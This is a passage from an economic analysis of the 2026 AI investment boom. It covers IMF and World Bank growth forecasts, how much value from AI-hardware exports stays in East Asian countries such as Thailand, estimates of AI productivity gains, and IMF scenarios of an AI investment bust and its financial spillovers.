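| Economy | Contribution when all grow | Contribution when E shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| **World growth** | **3.0** | **2.5** |
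| 95% of world growth | 2.85 | 2.38 |
| **Economies needed to reach it** | **5** | **3** |

The contraction lowers total growth, so fewer of the largest economies are needed to reach 95% of it. In the second case, A to D together account for 112% of world growth. If IMF staff instead counted only the growth of expanding economies, four economies would be needed to reach 95%.

The effect on the real figure could be substantial because the economies near the cut-off are small. An economy that produces 0.3% of world GDP and grows by 3% adds about 0.009 points to world growth. Saudi Arabia produces a little over 1% of world GDP at purchasing power parity, so the 5-point cut to its growth forecast lowered forecast world growth by about 0.06 points, as much as six or seven of these small economies add. The Gulf's losses may therefore explain a good part of the drop from 54 to 32, but the exact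 share is uncertain because the April forecasts already included some damage from the war.

World growth is always concentrated because world output is. China produces about a fifth of world GDP at purchasing power parity, India a little over 8% and the United States about 15%. Growing at 4.5%, 7.0% and 2.3% respectively, they contribute about 1.8 of the 3.1 percentage points of world growth, or nearly 60%. Taiwan and Korea together contribute about 5%. The fall since April is better evidence of a split than the figure of 32, but it does not measure how much growth comes from AI.

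The IMF also lowered its forecasts for about 47% of economies, or roughly 90 of the nearly 200 it covers. Downgrades could be this common while the world forecast rose because the count gives Kuwait the same weight as the United States.

### East Asia depends on AI exports

On October 6, the World Bank published forecasts for the developing economies of East Asia and the Pacific, a group that excludes Korea, Taiwan and Japan. It expected the group to grow by 4.5% in 2026, 4.4% in 2027 and 4.3% in 2028. The table compares its 2026 forecasts with the IMF's, using figures from International Business Times' *East Asia Is Getting An AI Export Boost* (2026).

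| Economy | World Bank, April | World Bank, October | IMF, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 6.3% | 7.4% | 8.4% |
| Malaysia | 4.4% | 5.1% | 5.2% |
| Thailand | 1.3% | 2.0% | – |
| China | – | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Whole region | 4.2% | 4.5% | – |

The IMF and the World Bank nearly agree on Malaysia and China but differ by one percentage point on Vietnam, although they published their forecasts a week apart. Both expect China's growth to slow from about 5% in 2025. The World Bank attributes the slowdown to a weak job market and the long property slump, which outweigh strong demand for technology.

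The Bank attributed much of the region's upgrade to high-tech investment and exports. High energy prices also did less damage than the Bank's economists had feared because of market adjustments, renewable energy, stored fuel and consumer subsidies, Xinhua reported. The Pacific island countries had less protection, and the Bank cut their growth forecast by 0.5 percentage points.

AI-related products accounted for more than half of export growth in most East Asian and Pacific economies, and more than 70% in Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. Excluding these products, the region's trade growth was weak or negative, according to 金融界's *世界银行上调东亚及太平洋地区增长预期至4.5% 警告AI产业集中风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site.

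Thailand and Vietnam both rely on AI goods for most of their export growth, but Vietnam's economy is growing more than three times as fast. Most of that gap existed before the boom strengthened, since the World Bank's April forecasts were already 5 points apart. The upgrades since then, of 0.7 and 1.1 points, are a better indication of how much growth the boom has added.

### How much of the money stays in Thailand

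In its monetary policy report for the third quarter of 2026, the Bank of Thailand examined how much the country's economy gains from AI exports. The public broadcaster Thai PBS summarized the report in November.

Thailand's AI-related exports include communications equipment, hard drives, solid-state drives, servers and electrical generators. They grew by 29.9% in 2025, and in the first eight months of 2026 they were 54% higher than a year earlier. Total exports rose by 18.9% over the same eight months.

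In Thailand, the top 1% of exporters, about 69 companies, accounted for 83% of AI-related exports. Over 70% of these companies were foreign, and imported inputs made up 68% of the value of the group's exports. Thai factories mostly work in the middle and later stages of production, buying chips and electronic parts abroad and turning them into finished equipment.

For every $100 that these large firms export, then, only about $32 is value added in Thailand. GDP includes all $32, whoever owns the factory. But if half of that $32 were profit and 70% of the profit went to foreign owners, they would receive about $11, leaving about $21 for Thai workers, suppliers, shareholders and the government.

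Rising import content also makes export growth overstate the growth in Thai value added. If imported inputs had been 60% of export value a year earlier, $100 of exports would have contained $40 of Thai value added. After 54% growth, with imported inputs at about 68%, $154 of exports would contain $49. Thai value added would have grown by 23%, less than half as fast as exports. The 60% is hypothetical, but the Bank of Thailand found that imports of chips and other parts were increasing.

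Korea keeps more of the gain because it makes memory chips, which are scarce. When memory prices rise, Korean chipmakers collect the increase, while a Thai factory that assembles servers passes most of the added cost on to the buyer. The server's export value rises, but the assembler may earn no more per machine.

The boom has so far done little to widen the range of goods Thailand makes. Products it already exported accounted for 76% of the growth in its AI-related exports, and new products, such as power turbines and display modules, for only 2%. The United States bought 41% of these exports, so Thailand also depends heavily on one customer.

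Thailand still gains from the boom, because even a third of a fast-growing total is worth having. The World Bank raised its forecast for the country by as much as it raised Malaysia's. But the value of a country's AI exports is a poor measure of what its people earn from them.

### Poor countries that import energy

Countries with neither energy nor AI hardware to sell face what IMF staff called "the most difficult configuration". Many low-income countries are in this group. IMF economist Petya Koeva Brooks told reporters in July that the war had affected most of the world, while the technology boom was concentrated in a smaller group of countries, according to Axios.

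The damage starts with fuel prices. In October, refined petroleum products still cost 70% to 95% more than before the war, according to Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026). That is much more than the 41% rise in the IMF's average crude price for the year, and it matters more to countries that have few refineries and import refined diesel and petrol.

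A weaker currency raises the local price of fuel further. If fuel costs 80% more in dollars and the currency loses 10% of its dollar value, the local price doubles (1.8 ÷ 0.9 = 2). Food becomes more expensive too, because farmers and truckers use diesel.

Rich countries can borrow to pay for fuel subsidies, but many poor ones already have large debts to refinance. Rising interest rates in the major economies make new loans more expensive for poor countries too. According to Nukta's *IMF's Georgieva warns global growth remains vulnerable despite stronger 2026 outlook*, Georgieva said debt costs were limiting what low-income countries could spend on infrastructure, health and education. They were also receiving less aid and much less money from lenders outside the Paris Club, a group of mostly Western creditor governments.

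Korea faced higher fuel bills too, but its chip exports brought in extra dollars and tax revenue. Countries that export tea or clothing had no similar surge in orders to pay for their fuel. IMF staff warned that the recent shocks could therefore widen income gaps between and within countries.

In October, the World Bank raised its growth forecasts for nearly three-quarters of the countries in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to its *Regional Economic Updates* (2026). Some of these countries export oil or metals and benefit from high prices. A country with a raised forecast is doing better than forecasters previously expected, but it may still be growing more slowly than it would have without the war.

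The region's population grows by about 2.5% a year, so its economy must grow at least that fast to keep average income from falling. The World Bank judged that growth was still too slow to reduce poverty substantially or create enough jobs for the region's growing workforce.

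## Can productivity gains sustain growth after the building boom?

Countries that sell neither AI hardware nor energy have gained little from the building of data centers, but they could still gain from using AI. A bank in Kenya, for example, can use it to answer customers faster without making chips. Building data centers raises demand only while construction crews and chip factories have orders, but using AI may raise productivity, which economists usually measure as output per hour of work, and that gain can last long after the building boom ends.

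The IMF's forecasts so far include little of this second effect. In *Global Economy Tested Again* (April 2026), IMF staff hoped that government support and other favorable conditions would sustain the world economy through the war and until AI productivity gains sped up growth. By October, they still thought it unclear when or by how much AI would increase what economies can supply, 中国证券报 reported.

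### What has to replace construction

Over the long run, an economy grows because people work more hours or produce more per hour. A building boom adds to growth only while spending on it keeps rising. If AI investment adds 0.3 percentage points to world growth in 2026 and then levels off, productivity growth would have to be 0.3 points faster every year to replace that contribution. A one-time productivity gain of 0.3% would replace it for only one year.

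The IMF expects world growth to rise to 3.4% in 2027 even as the AI boom moderates. This forecast does not depend on productivity gains, because most of the pickup probably comes from the Gulf. In July, IMF staff expected growth in the Middle East and Central Asia to jump from 0.7% in 2026 to 6.5% in 2027. The region produces roughly 7.5% of world GDP at purchasing power parity, so the jump adds about 0.4 percentage points to world growth, which equals the entire acceleration staff forecast at the time. Reopening the Strait of Hormuz can provide that lift only once, so productivity matters more from 2028.

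Growth without AI has been slowing for two decades. The World Bank estimates that global potential growth, the fastest rate an economy can sustain without adding to inflation, fell from 3.6% a year in the 2000s to 2.8% in the 2010s, and projects about 2.2% for the 2020s. The IMF's July growth forecasts at market exchange rates, probably the closest comparison, were 2.4% for 2026 and 2.8% for 2027, so the world economy may already be growing faster than it can sustain.

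More than 40% of the slowdown came from weaker growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital. That growth rate fell from about 1.4% a year in the 2000s to 1.1% in the 2010s, and the World Bank expects about 0.8% this decade unless technology changes the trend.

Continued construction also depends on productivity gains. Cloud companies will keep buying processors only if customers pay for AI services, and most business customers will pay only if AI saves them money or helps them sell more. Adrian and Gourinchas warned that frequent upgrades of advanced processors would reduce profits. If the $30 billion of hardware in a typical one-gigawatt data center lasts five years, the owner has to replace an average of $6 billion of it every year. Companies that don't earn the AI profits they hoped for will probably cut that spending, and their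 share prices could fall too.

### Large gains on single tasks

IMF staff wrote in October that studies find large gains on specific tasks, in contrast to the "relatively modest effects observed in economy-wide data", IANS reported.

One of the best-known task studies, published in 2025 by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, covers 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines. Their employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. It introduced the assistant in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. Access raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most.

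Some other studies of information work find gains of 50% or more, according to the World Bank. But expert users sometimes gain little or even become slower. An expert may already know the answer and lose time checking the AI's.

AI's effect on productivity is harder to identify in national data. The US economy grew by 2.1% in 2025, and IMF staff noted in April that strong activity had come with low employment growth. Output per worker rises when output grows faster than employment, and by July staff were listing productivity among the reasons for US growth. AI may have contributed, but new equipment unrelated to AI or a shift of workers into more productive industries would also raise output per worker.

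### Why the gains shrink on the way to GDP

A 15% gain on one task raises a country's productivity by far less, because the task is only part of a job and the job is only part of the economy. The World Bank reports estimates that AI will make 5% to 15% of tasks in the United States more productive, after allowing for how widely firms adopt it. The table combines that range with the gains from task studies, assuming that a task's share of all tasks equals its share of working time.

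| Share of working time affected | Gain in output per hour on that work | Working time saved | Rise in output per hour overall | Rise per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.07 points |
| 5% | 50% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.2 points |
| 15% | 15% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.2 points |
| 15% | 50% | 5.0% | 5.3% | 0.5 points |

In the last row, work that took 15 hours out of every 100 takes 10, so the same output needs 95 hours. The economist Daron Acemoglu uses similar reasoning to estimate that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. For AI to add a full point a year for a decade, workers would have to produce almost three times as much per hour on 15% of the work, or AI would have to help with a much larger share.

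The World Bank reported in June that fewer than one in five American firms were using AI. That figure can overstate how much work has changed, since a firm counts as a user even if only one team drafts emails with AI. Use is concentrated among managers and highly educated office workers. The firms that adopted AI first may be those with the most to gain from it, in which case later adopters will gain less than the early studies suggest.

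An insurer whose staff use AI to write claim letters in half the time still won't pay claims any faster if each letter waits a week for a manager's signature. To get the full benefit, the firm has to reorganize by changing who approves what, retraining people and connecting the AI to its records. The hours staff spend on this work produce nothing to sell, so measured productivity may fall at first.

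Electricity took decades to raise productivity for the same reason. Steam-powered factories drove all their machines from one central shaft, and owners who replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. Larger gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. The World Bank cites an estimate that electrification eventually added about 0.9 points a year to productivity growth in Europe. Computers and the internet spread faster but added less, about 0.5 points a year in the United States.

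AI's success in some industries can limit its effect on the whole economy. If two industries each account for half of all spending, and productivity grows by 4% a year in one and not at all in the other, average growth is 2%. As the first industry's products become cheaper, its share of spending may fall to 30%, which would lower average growth to 1.2%. Economists call this Baumol's growth disease. If AI makes software very cheap, people will spend a larger share of their income on services like nursing care and haircuts, where productivity rises slowly.

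GDP misses some of AI's benefits. A tenant who asks a free chatbot about a lease instead of paying a lawyer $200 may get equally good advice, but measured output falls by $200. If a support agent gives better answers at the same price, the improvement adds nothing to GDP unless statisticians adjust for quality. Even gains that GDP does capture are hard to detect when they are small. The IMF often revises its estimate of a year's world growth by 0.3 percentage points after the year has ended, which is more than AI could plausibly have added to productivity growth so far.

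The small share of tasks AI affects and its incomplete adoption could explain most of the gap on their own. If AI raised output per hour by 15% on a tenth of the work in a fifth of the economy, total output per hour would rise by only about 0.3%.

### How much growth AI use could add

The first of the IMF's two upside estimates from 2026 puts world output 0.3% above the baseline in 2026. The second, from October, combines extra data center construction with larger and earlier productivity gains, and puts output 0.6% above the baseline by 2029.

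The United States and Asia gain the most in the October scenario. 中国证券报 reported that China's gain comes mainly from more investment at home and its central place in Asian supply chains. Productivity alone must therefore account for less than China's total gain.

Other estimates range much more widely. The table lists them by size, including the figure of up to 0.8 points that Georgieva gave at the India AI Impact Summit.

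| Estimate | Coverage | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States, ten years | 0.07 points |
| IMF, October scenario | World, to 2029, including extra investment | About 0.2 points |
| World Bank, midpoint of published estimates | World, 2026 to 2039 | 0.6 points |
| Georgieva | World, possible gain | Up to 0.8 points |
| Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani | United States, about ten years | About 1 point |
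| World Bank, transformative scenario | World, 2026 to 2039 | About 1.9 points |

At Georgieva's upper figure, world GDP would be about 2.4% higher after three years, four times the gain in the October scenario.

In the transformative scenario, the World Bank assumes AI lifts world productivity growth to 2.7% a year, matching the strongest decade on record in any economy. The 2030s would then be the best decade for world growth since the 1970s. Adding the midpoint estimate of 0.6 points to this decade's potential growth of 2.2% gives 2.8%, which only matches the 2010s pace. The World Bank describes its scenarios as upper bounds because it assumes poor countries gain as much as rich ones. It also leaves out the time adoption takes.

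AI investment probably adds 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points to world growth in 2026. Once construction levels off, productivity gains at the World Bank's midpoint would more than replace that contribution, but gains at Acemoglu's rate would be too small to replace it, even if the whole world achieved them.

### Readiness and the energy mix

Countries differ in how much of this gain they can capture. IMF researchers score 174 economies from 0 to 1 on an AI Preparedness Index, which covers physical and digital infrastructure, workers' skills, regulation and institutions. Emerging and developing economies score much lower on average than advanced ones.

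A chart in the IMF's October outlook, "AI Preparedness versus Energy Mix", compares countries' readiness for AI with the kinds of energy they use. IMF staff said countries need both the ability to adopt AI and a reliable energy supply, and that those relying heavily on fossil fuels are more exposed to geopolitical shocks, IANS reported. Among countries with skilled workers and good networks, those with plenty of hydroelectric or nuclear power can expand their use of AI with less risk of a distant war raising their electricity prices than those that burn imported gas.

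The share of fossil fuels is an imperfect measure of that risk. The United States burns a great deal of gas but produces it at home, and IMF staff found in April that net energy exporters had avoided the downgrades that importers received. A country also doesn't need its own data centers to use AI, since people in Nairobi can use servers abroad, although weak power grids and networks still limit how many people can do so.

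In 2022, only one in four people in low-income countries used the internet. These countries had less than 0.1% of the world's data center capacity in mid-2025 and accounted for less than 1% of ChatGPT use, according to the World Bank. They also have less room for productivity gains because about 26% of their jobs involve tasks that AI could affect, compared with 60% in advanced economies.

The World Bank sees more promise for these countries in "small AI", meaning cheaper models that run on phones with poor internet connections. A farmer could use one to identify a crop disease. The model would need training data in local languages, which many existing systems lack.

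### Will the gains come quickly or slowly?

Economists who expect fast gains can point out that task studies lag behind the technology. The support agents in Brynjolfsson's study used an assistant that predated ChatGPT, and models have since become far more capable. Better models can raise both the share of work that AI affects and the gain on that work, the two numbers in the calculation above. AI also needs less new equipment in offices than electricity did in factories, because most office workers already have a computer and an internet connection.

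AI could have an even larger effect by speeding up research. Helping people write reports faster raises productivity only until everyone uses AI, whereas helping scientists find new drugs and materials sooner can keep growth higher for much longer, because each year's discoveries add to the last. Most American estimates assume a one-time gain spread over about ten years, so they would be too low if AI sped up research on a large scale.

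The case for slow productivity gains rests more on obstacles to using AI than on what models can do. Acemoglu expects complex tasks to be hard to automate, a view that rapid progress in AI has weakened. The need to reorganize work is a stronger objection, because a better model does not by itself change a hospital's rules or a bank's approval process. Shortages of energy and equipment can also limit the use of AI. IMF staff wrote in July that gains would be larger and last longer if governments eased limits on energy and infrastructure, widened access to critical inputs and helped workers move between industries.

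Rapid progress makes the lowest estimates less likely, but it is weak evidence about the next two or three years. If the growth in data center spending slows in 2027, as the companies' plans and bank forecasts suggest, large productivity gains would have to arrive within about a year to fully make up for the slowdown. Electricity took decades to raise productivity substantially. AI will probably be faster, but a few years of weaker growth before the gains arrive are quite possible.

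## What would a fall in AI investment do to growth?

A delay in productivity gains would do more harm if AI spending fell in the meantime. Even level spending would stop adding to growth, because only the yearly increase counts toward the growth rate. The table shows four years of a hypothetical boom. AI investment was $400 billion in the year before the boom, the rest of the economy grows by 2.8% a year, and world GDP stays at $120 trillion to keep the arithmetic simple.

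| Year | AI investment | Change from previous year | Effect on world growth | World growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $760 billion | +$360 billion | +0.3 points | 3.1% |
| 2 | $1,000 billion | +$240 billion | +0.2 points | 3.0% |
| 3 | $1,000 billion | 0 | 0 | 2.8% |
| 4 | $640 billion | −$360 billion | −0.3 points | 2.5% |

In year 3, companies match their record spending of $1,000 billion, so their investment adds nothing to growth. In year 4, spending falls to $640 billion, which is still 60% more than before the boom, and the fall takes 0.3 percentage points off growth. If spending stays at that level, growth returns to 2.8% in year 5, but output remains about 0.3% lower than if companies had kept spending $1,000 billion.

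This is only the direct effect. A fall in AI investment would probably come with lower share prices and more expensive credit, which could reduce growth more than the canceled orders would.

### How disappointment would spread

In January 2026, IMF staff described how a bust might start. If AI raised productivity by less than companies had hoped, technology firms would cut investment sharply, and firms in other industries would spend less on adopting AI. In April, IMF staff noted that profits and investment might fall even if the productivity gains arrived, because tougher competition could reduce what AI companies can charge.

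A cloud company that expects less revenue would first drop the data centers it has not started, then buy fewer servers for the ones it is finishing. Firms further up the supply chain can lose a larger share of their sales. Suppose a chipmaker owns 100 machines, replaces 10 every year and buys another 20 to expand. If demand for chips merely stops growing, its orders fall from 30 machines to 10, and the machine maker loses two thirds of its sales to that customer.

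If AI investment fell, countries that export hardware would bear much of the lost income. In the earlier example, canceling an American order for $100 of servers would cost Taiwan $45, the United States $30 and Korea $25. Taiwan and Korea would lose more relative to GDP because their economies are far smaller. Hardware exporters would also lose income if prices fell. Much of the jump in Korea's current account surplus in 2026 could reverse if the shortage of memory chips ended. Because lower prices reduce income without directly reducing output, real GDP would at first fall by less than income.

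A 20% fall in American shares would destroy wealth equal to about 45% of US GDP. If shareholders cut their spending by two cents for each dollar lost, consumption would fall by 0.9% of GDP. Adrian and Gourinchas pointed out that some of that drop in consumption would occur abroad, because foreigners had been buying more American shares for a decade.

A fall in AI investment could tighten credit, because lenders that lose money on technology companies, or fear they will, charge all risky borrowers more. A furniture maker with no connection to AI might then postpone a new factory. Tighter credit is the main way a bust would reach countries that had gained nothing from the boom. Adrian and Gourinchas warned that many indebted and low-income countries would face weaker demand for their exports and higher borrowing costs.

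Some effects would partly offset the loss of growth. Electricians and builders could move to other projects, phone makers would pay less for memory, and the United States would import fewer servers. Central banks could also cut interest rates. But these adjustments take time. IMF staff expected moving workers and capital to other industries to be costly, and some unused equipment would become obsolete before anyone found a use for it.

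### What IMF staff have estimated

IMF staff have published at least three estimates of the economic damage from scenarios that include an AI correction. The January estimate is based on the October 2025 scenario, so the estimates come from two sets of calculations.

| Publication | What goes wrong | World output in 2026 compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 outlook | A modest fall in US share prices, partly for AI companies; tighter credit; higher government bond yields | 0.6% lower |
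| January 2026 update | A moderate fall in AI share prices as part of a general tightening of financial conditions | 0.4% lower |
| April 2026 outlook | A sharp fall in AI investment and share prices; tighter credit; higher government bond yields; weaker demand for American assets | 1.2% lower |

In October 2025, IMF staff modelled a fall in AI shares only as part of a broader credit shock, which raised companies' borrowing costs for two years by 0.5 percentage points in advanced economies and China and by 1 point in other emerging markets. The 0.6% in the table combines the effects of this shock and higher government bond yields. The 0.4% that staff quoted in January is probably the part due to tighter credit and lower share prices, but they did not explain how they separated it.

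That October scenario also included higher tariffs, disrupted supply chains, higher inflation expectations and weaker demand for American assets. Together, the shocks lowered world output by 1.2% in 2026. The April scenario has the same total by coincidence, because it contains no new tariffs and a much larger AI shock.

### The April scenario in detail

The IMF (2026) published its fullest account of an AI bust in April, under the title "AI Disappoints, Risk Off Ensues". In a "risk-off" episode, investors sell risky assets and look for safer ones. The staff built the account in layers, so readers can see where the damage comes from.

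In the first layer, businesses lower their expectations of AI, and total US investment falls 3% below the forecast in 2026, with smaller direct cuts elsewhere. In the second layer, share prices fall by 20% in the United States and 15% in other countries. Companies' borrowing costs rise by 0.75 percentage points in the United States, 0.5 points in other advanced economies and China, and 0.75 to 1 point in other emerging markets.

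The third layer raises the term premium, the extra interest that investors want for lending to governments for many years instead of a few months. It rises by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points in advanced economies and by 0.75 to 1 percentage point in emerging markets. Investors also become less willing to hold American assets, and the dollar falls 6% against other currencies.

| Layer | Effect on world output |
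|---|---|
| Lower AI investment | −0.2% to −0.3% in 2026–27 |
| Lower share prices and tighter credit | −0.6% to −0.7% in 2026–27 |
| Higher term premiums | −0.3% in 2026 |
| Weaker demand for American assets | About zero |
| **All layers together** | **−1.2% in 2026** |

Roughly three quarters or more of the loss therefore comes from financial markets. This explains how a bust could reduce world output by 1.2% when AI investment probably adds only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points to growth. If falling share prices would do this much harm, rising share prices may also have helped growth by more than a count of servers and buildings would indicate.

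For the second layer, IMF staff found that lower asset prices would reduce US consumption by 1% of GDP in 2026, close to the 0.9% from the two-cents calculation above.

US output falls by 1.5% in the scenario, but lower investment reduces it by only 0.3% in 2026 and 0.6% in 2027, partly because much of the canceled equipment would have been imported. Output falls by 1% in the euro area, which supplies little AI hardware but would suffer from lower share prices, more expensive credit and a stronger euro. Chinese output falls by only 0.3%, because China keeps its currency close to the dollar and its exports become cheaper as the dollar falls.

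Given these figures, world output can fall by 1.2% only if the remaining countries lose about 1.5% on average, as much as the United States. Many of them have little part in the AI boom, but their losses are large because borrowing costs rise most in emerging markets.

The staff did not publish separate results for Taiwan or Korea. They estimated that the first layer would lower output in China, Japan and emerging Asia by 0.2% to 0.4%, but an average across such a large region is a poor guide to the effect on an economy that depends on chip exports.

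If an AI bust lowered output by 1.2% in the first year, growth that year would be about 1.2 percentage points lower. That would have cut the April forecast for world growth in 2026 from 3.1% to 1.9%. In April, IMF staff saw a 25% chance that growth would fall below 2% that year for any reason. They gave no probability for an AI bust.

A bust now would come too late to lower 2026 growth by that much, but the same shock in 2027 would lower growth from the 3.4% forecast in October to about 2.2%. The first layer alone would lower it to 3.1% or 3.2%. Because the financial shocks fade over the following years, growth would later exceed the forecast for a time as output recovered.

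The assumed 3% fall in investment looks mild by the standards of December 2026. The United States invests roughly a fifth of its GDP, so the fall would be about $190 billion a year, a quarter of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026. If AI companies cut their spending by half, the first layer could be about twice as large.

### Has the IMF modeled an AI bust since April?

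In July, IMF staff listed a correction in "technology-driven expectations" among the risks to growth. They judged the overall risks more balanced than in April, but still more likely to lower growth than raise it.

The October outlook also has a box on risks. According to the report's contents pages, the scenario with its own table there is called "Commodity and Bond Market", which suggests expensive raw materials and higher government borrowing costs rather than a fall in AI investment. IMF staff also simulated a stronger AI boom for October. It is unclear whether any October scenario includes an AI bust, so April's figures remain the best available guide.

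Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, summarize the October edition of the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report*, a twice-yearly study of financial markets. They name an AI-driven fall in markets as one of three growing risks but don't estimate how much it would reduce output. They also report a test of how banks would cope with a severe downturn, which they don't describe as an AI bust. In that test, banks holding 22% of the world's banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier.

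### An AI bust during an energy shock

In April, IMF staff modeled an AI bust separately from their adverse scenario for energy. Subtracting both losses from April's reference forecast gives world growth of 1.3% (3.1 − 0.6 − 1.2), but growth could be higher or lower than this if both shocks happened together.

It counts some damage twice, because both scenarios include more expensive credit for companies. A bust would also reduce demand for oil and so lower its price. On the other hand, in the April model central banks can respond to a bust by cutting interest rates, which would be harder while expensive energy kept inflation high. Governments that had already borrowed to subsidize fuel would have less money to support the economy.

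The two shocks could also arrive together because one can cause the other. Vamvakidis and Wu note that higher energy prices have pushed up government bond yields, and that higher yields can lower the value of AI companies. Investors value a company by estimating what its future profits are worth today. At an interest rate of 5%, $100 of profit in ten years is worth $61 now, but at 6% it is worth only $56, a fall of 9%. The same rise in rates lowers the value of profit due next year by 1%. Rising rates therefore tend to hurt share prices most at companies whose value depends on profits far in the future.

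### Concentrated shares, debt and circular deals

Kurtenbach reported that Athanasios Vamvakidis, deputy director of the IMF's Monetary and Capital Markets Department, said in October that the risks included an AI-related fall in share prices, rising bond yields and cyberattacks. According to Xinhua, the financial stability report judged that none of these would necessarily threaten the financial system by itself. The danger comes from weaknesses that turn a limited loss into a widespread one, and AI companies have several such weaknesses.

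A few companies now account for much of the stock market's value. By January, IMF staff had found that shares in the seven largest American technology companies were pulling further away from the rest. If such companies make up a third of a share index and their shares fall by 40%, the index falls by about 13% even if every other share holds its value. People who save for retirement through an index fund therefore have a large stake in AI, even if they didn't intend to invest in it.

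Borrowing makes losses larger. If a company pays $10 billion for a data center from its own cash and the building's value falls by 30%, it loses 30% of its money. If it borrowed $7 billion of the price, the same fall wipes out its $3 billion stake, and any further loss may reach the lenders. Vamvakidis and Wu report that cloud companies are borrowing more and that investors have borrowed to buy AI shares. Those investors may have to sell quickly when prices drop, which pushes prices down further.

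The Bank of England gave a similar warning in late November, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, equal to about 40% of the four biggest spenders' planned capital spending. The Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. It considered share prices "stretched" on some measures, despite recent falls, and thought they depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

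"Circular" financing means that suppliers fund their own customers. For example, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI company that promises to buy $15 billion of its chips. The chipmaker reports strong orders, which lift its share price and help it raise money for more such deals. If the AI company fails to attract enough paying users, the chipmaker sells fewer chips and its $10 billion stake loses value. Lenders who relied on those orders are also less likely to be repaid.

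Vamvakidis and Wu report that IMF staff examined 14 of these deals made since 2023. Companies provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for commitments worth $1.4 trillion in future revenue. Even if all the financing went toward meeting those commitments, the other $450 billion would have to come from paying customers or new investors. The deals may be sound, since a supplier may know better than a bank which customers will succeed, but they make orders a less reliable sign of what AI's final users are willing to pay.

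Losses could also spread through lenders outside the banking system. Some pension funds and insurers hold private credit, meaning hard-to-sell loans that investment funds make directly to companies. Many of these institutions rely on the same asset managers, so they may all try to sell at once. Direct-lending funds have also promised some borrowers cash on demand. In a crisis those borrowers would claim it, leaving less for other companies.

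### How the boom compares with the dot-com years

In the late 1990s, investors bid up the shares of internet companies, and telecommunications firms spent heavily on networks. Share prices began to collapse in 2000, and the United States had a mild recession in 2001. Gourinchas saw "echoes" of that boom in AI investment in October 2025, and Georgieva warned that investors' mood could "turn on a dime", according to GlobalMarkets' *US and world economy at risk from AI bust* (2025).

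In January 2026, Adrian and Gourinchas estimated that the broad American share index might be overvalued by about half as much as in the dot-com years. Prices had risen less relative to profits because the companies leading the AI boom earn a great deal, while many internet companies of the 1990s had hardly any revenue.

The stock market, however, was worth 226% of US GDP in January 2026, compared with 132% in 2001. The April scenario's 20% fall is about half the size of the dot-com crash, which implies that share prices fell roughly 40% in that crash. The scenario would therefore destroy almost as much wealth relative to GDP (20% of 226%, or 45%) as the dot-com crash did (40% of 132%, or 53%).

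Debt is the least reassuring part of the comparison. The largest cloud companies at first paid for most of their data centers out of profits, a strength many dot-com firms lacked. Adrian and Gourinchas noted in January that borrowing was becoming more common, and the bond sales the Bank of England described show how widespread it has become.

The AI boom may also leave behind shorter-lived equipment than the 1990s boom did. Fiber-optic cables laid in the 1990s stayed useful for decades, and later internet companies used them cheaply. AI processors may be out of date in about five years, and computing hardware makes up about two thirds of a data center's cost, so most of the investment would lose its value quickly. The buildings and power connections would last longer.

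### Will the spending hold?

In a World Economic Forum survey from January 2026, 52% of chief economists expected US AI shares to fall over the following year and 40% expected them to rise, Trends MENA reported. Nearly three quarters thought a sharp fall would spread to the rest of the economy. In September, the Forum's *Chief Economists' Outlook* (2026) listed falling asset prices among economists' main concerns and called the outlook for AI investment uncertain, although AI was still their leading source of optimism.

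Fortune reported that the US stock market lost $1 trillion in value in late October because investors were worried about technology companies' spending plans. That was around 1.4% of the market's value of about $70 trillion, far less than the 20% fall in the April scenario.

Orders have held up better than share prices. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion. High-bandwidth memory is still scarce, so if one buyer cancels an order, another will probably buy the memory. Large technology companies can also keep investing through a bad year, because advertising, online shopping and ordinary cloud services bring in money regardless of what happens to AI.

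Contracts will keep part of the spending going. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. These commitments make a sudden stop less likely, but they would make a slump more painful, since a company has to pay for a leased data center even if it is half empty. Alphabet and Meta already spend more cash than their businesses generate, so they depend more on borrowing than they did a year ago.

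Spending currently looks more likely to grow more slowly than to fall. If the four companies' spending grows by 10% to 20% in 2027, as analysts cited by the WTO expect, the increase would add about 0.1 percentage points to world growth, on a rough calculation. If their spending reaches $1 trillion, as several banks forecast, the increase would add about 0.2 points. The same calculation gives almost 0.3 points for 2026.

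## What did policymakers in Bangkok say governments should do?

Governments can prepare for a possible slowdown in data center spending, although they can't decide how much Amazon or Microsoft will spend in 2027. High inflation makes preparing harder. At the Bangkok press briefing, Tenreyro said that expensive energy and AI demand have opposite effects on output but both raise prices, ThaiPublica reported.

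### How long inflation will last

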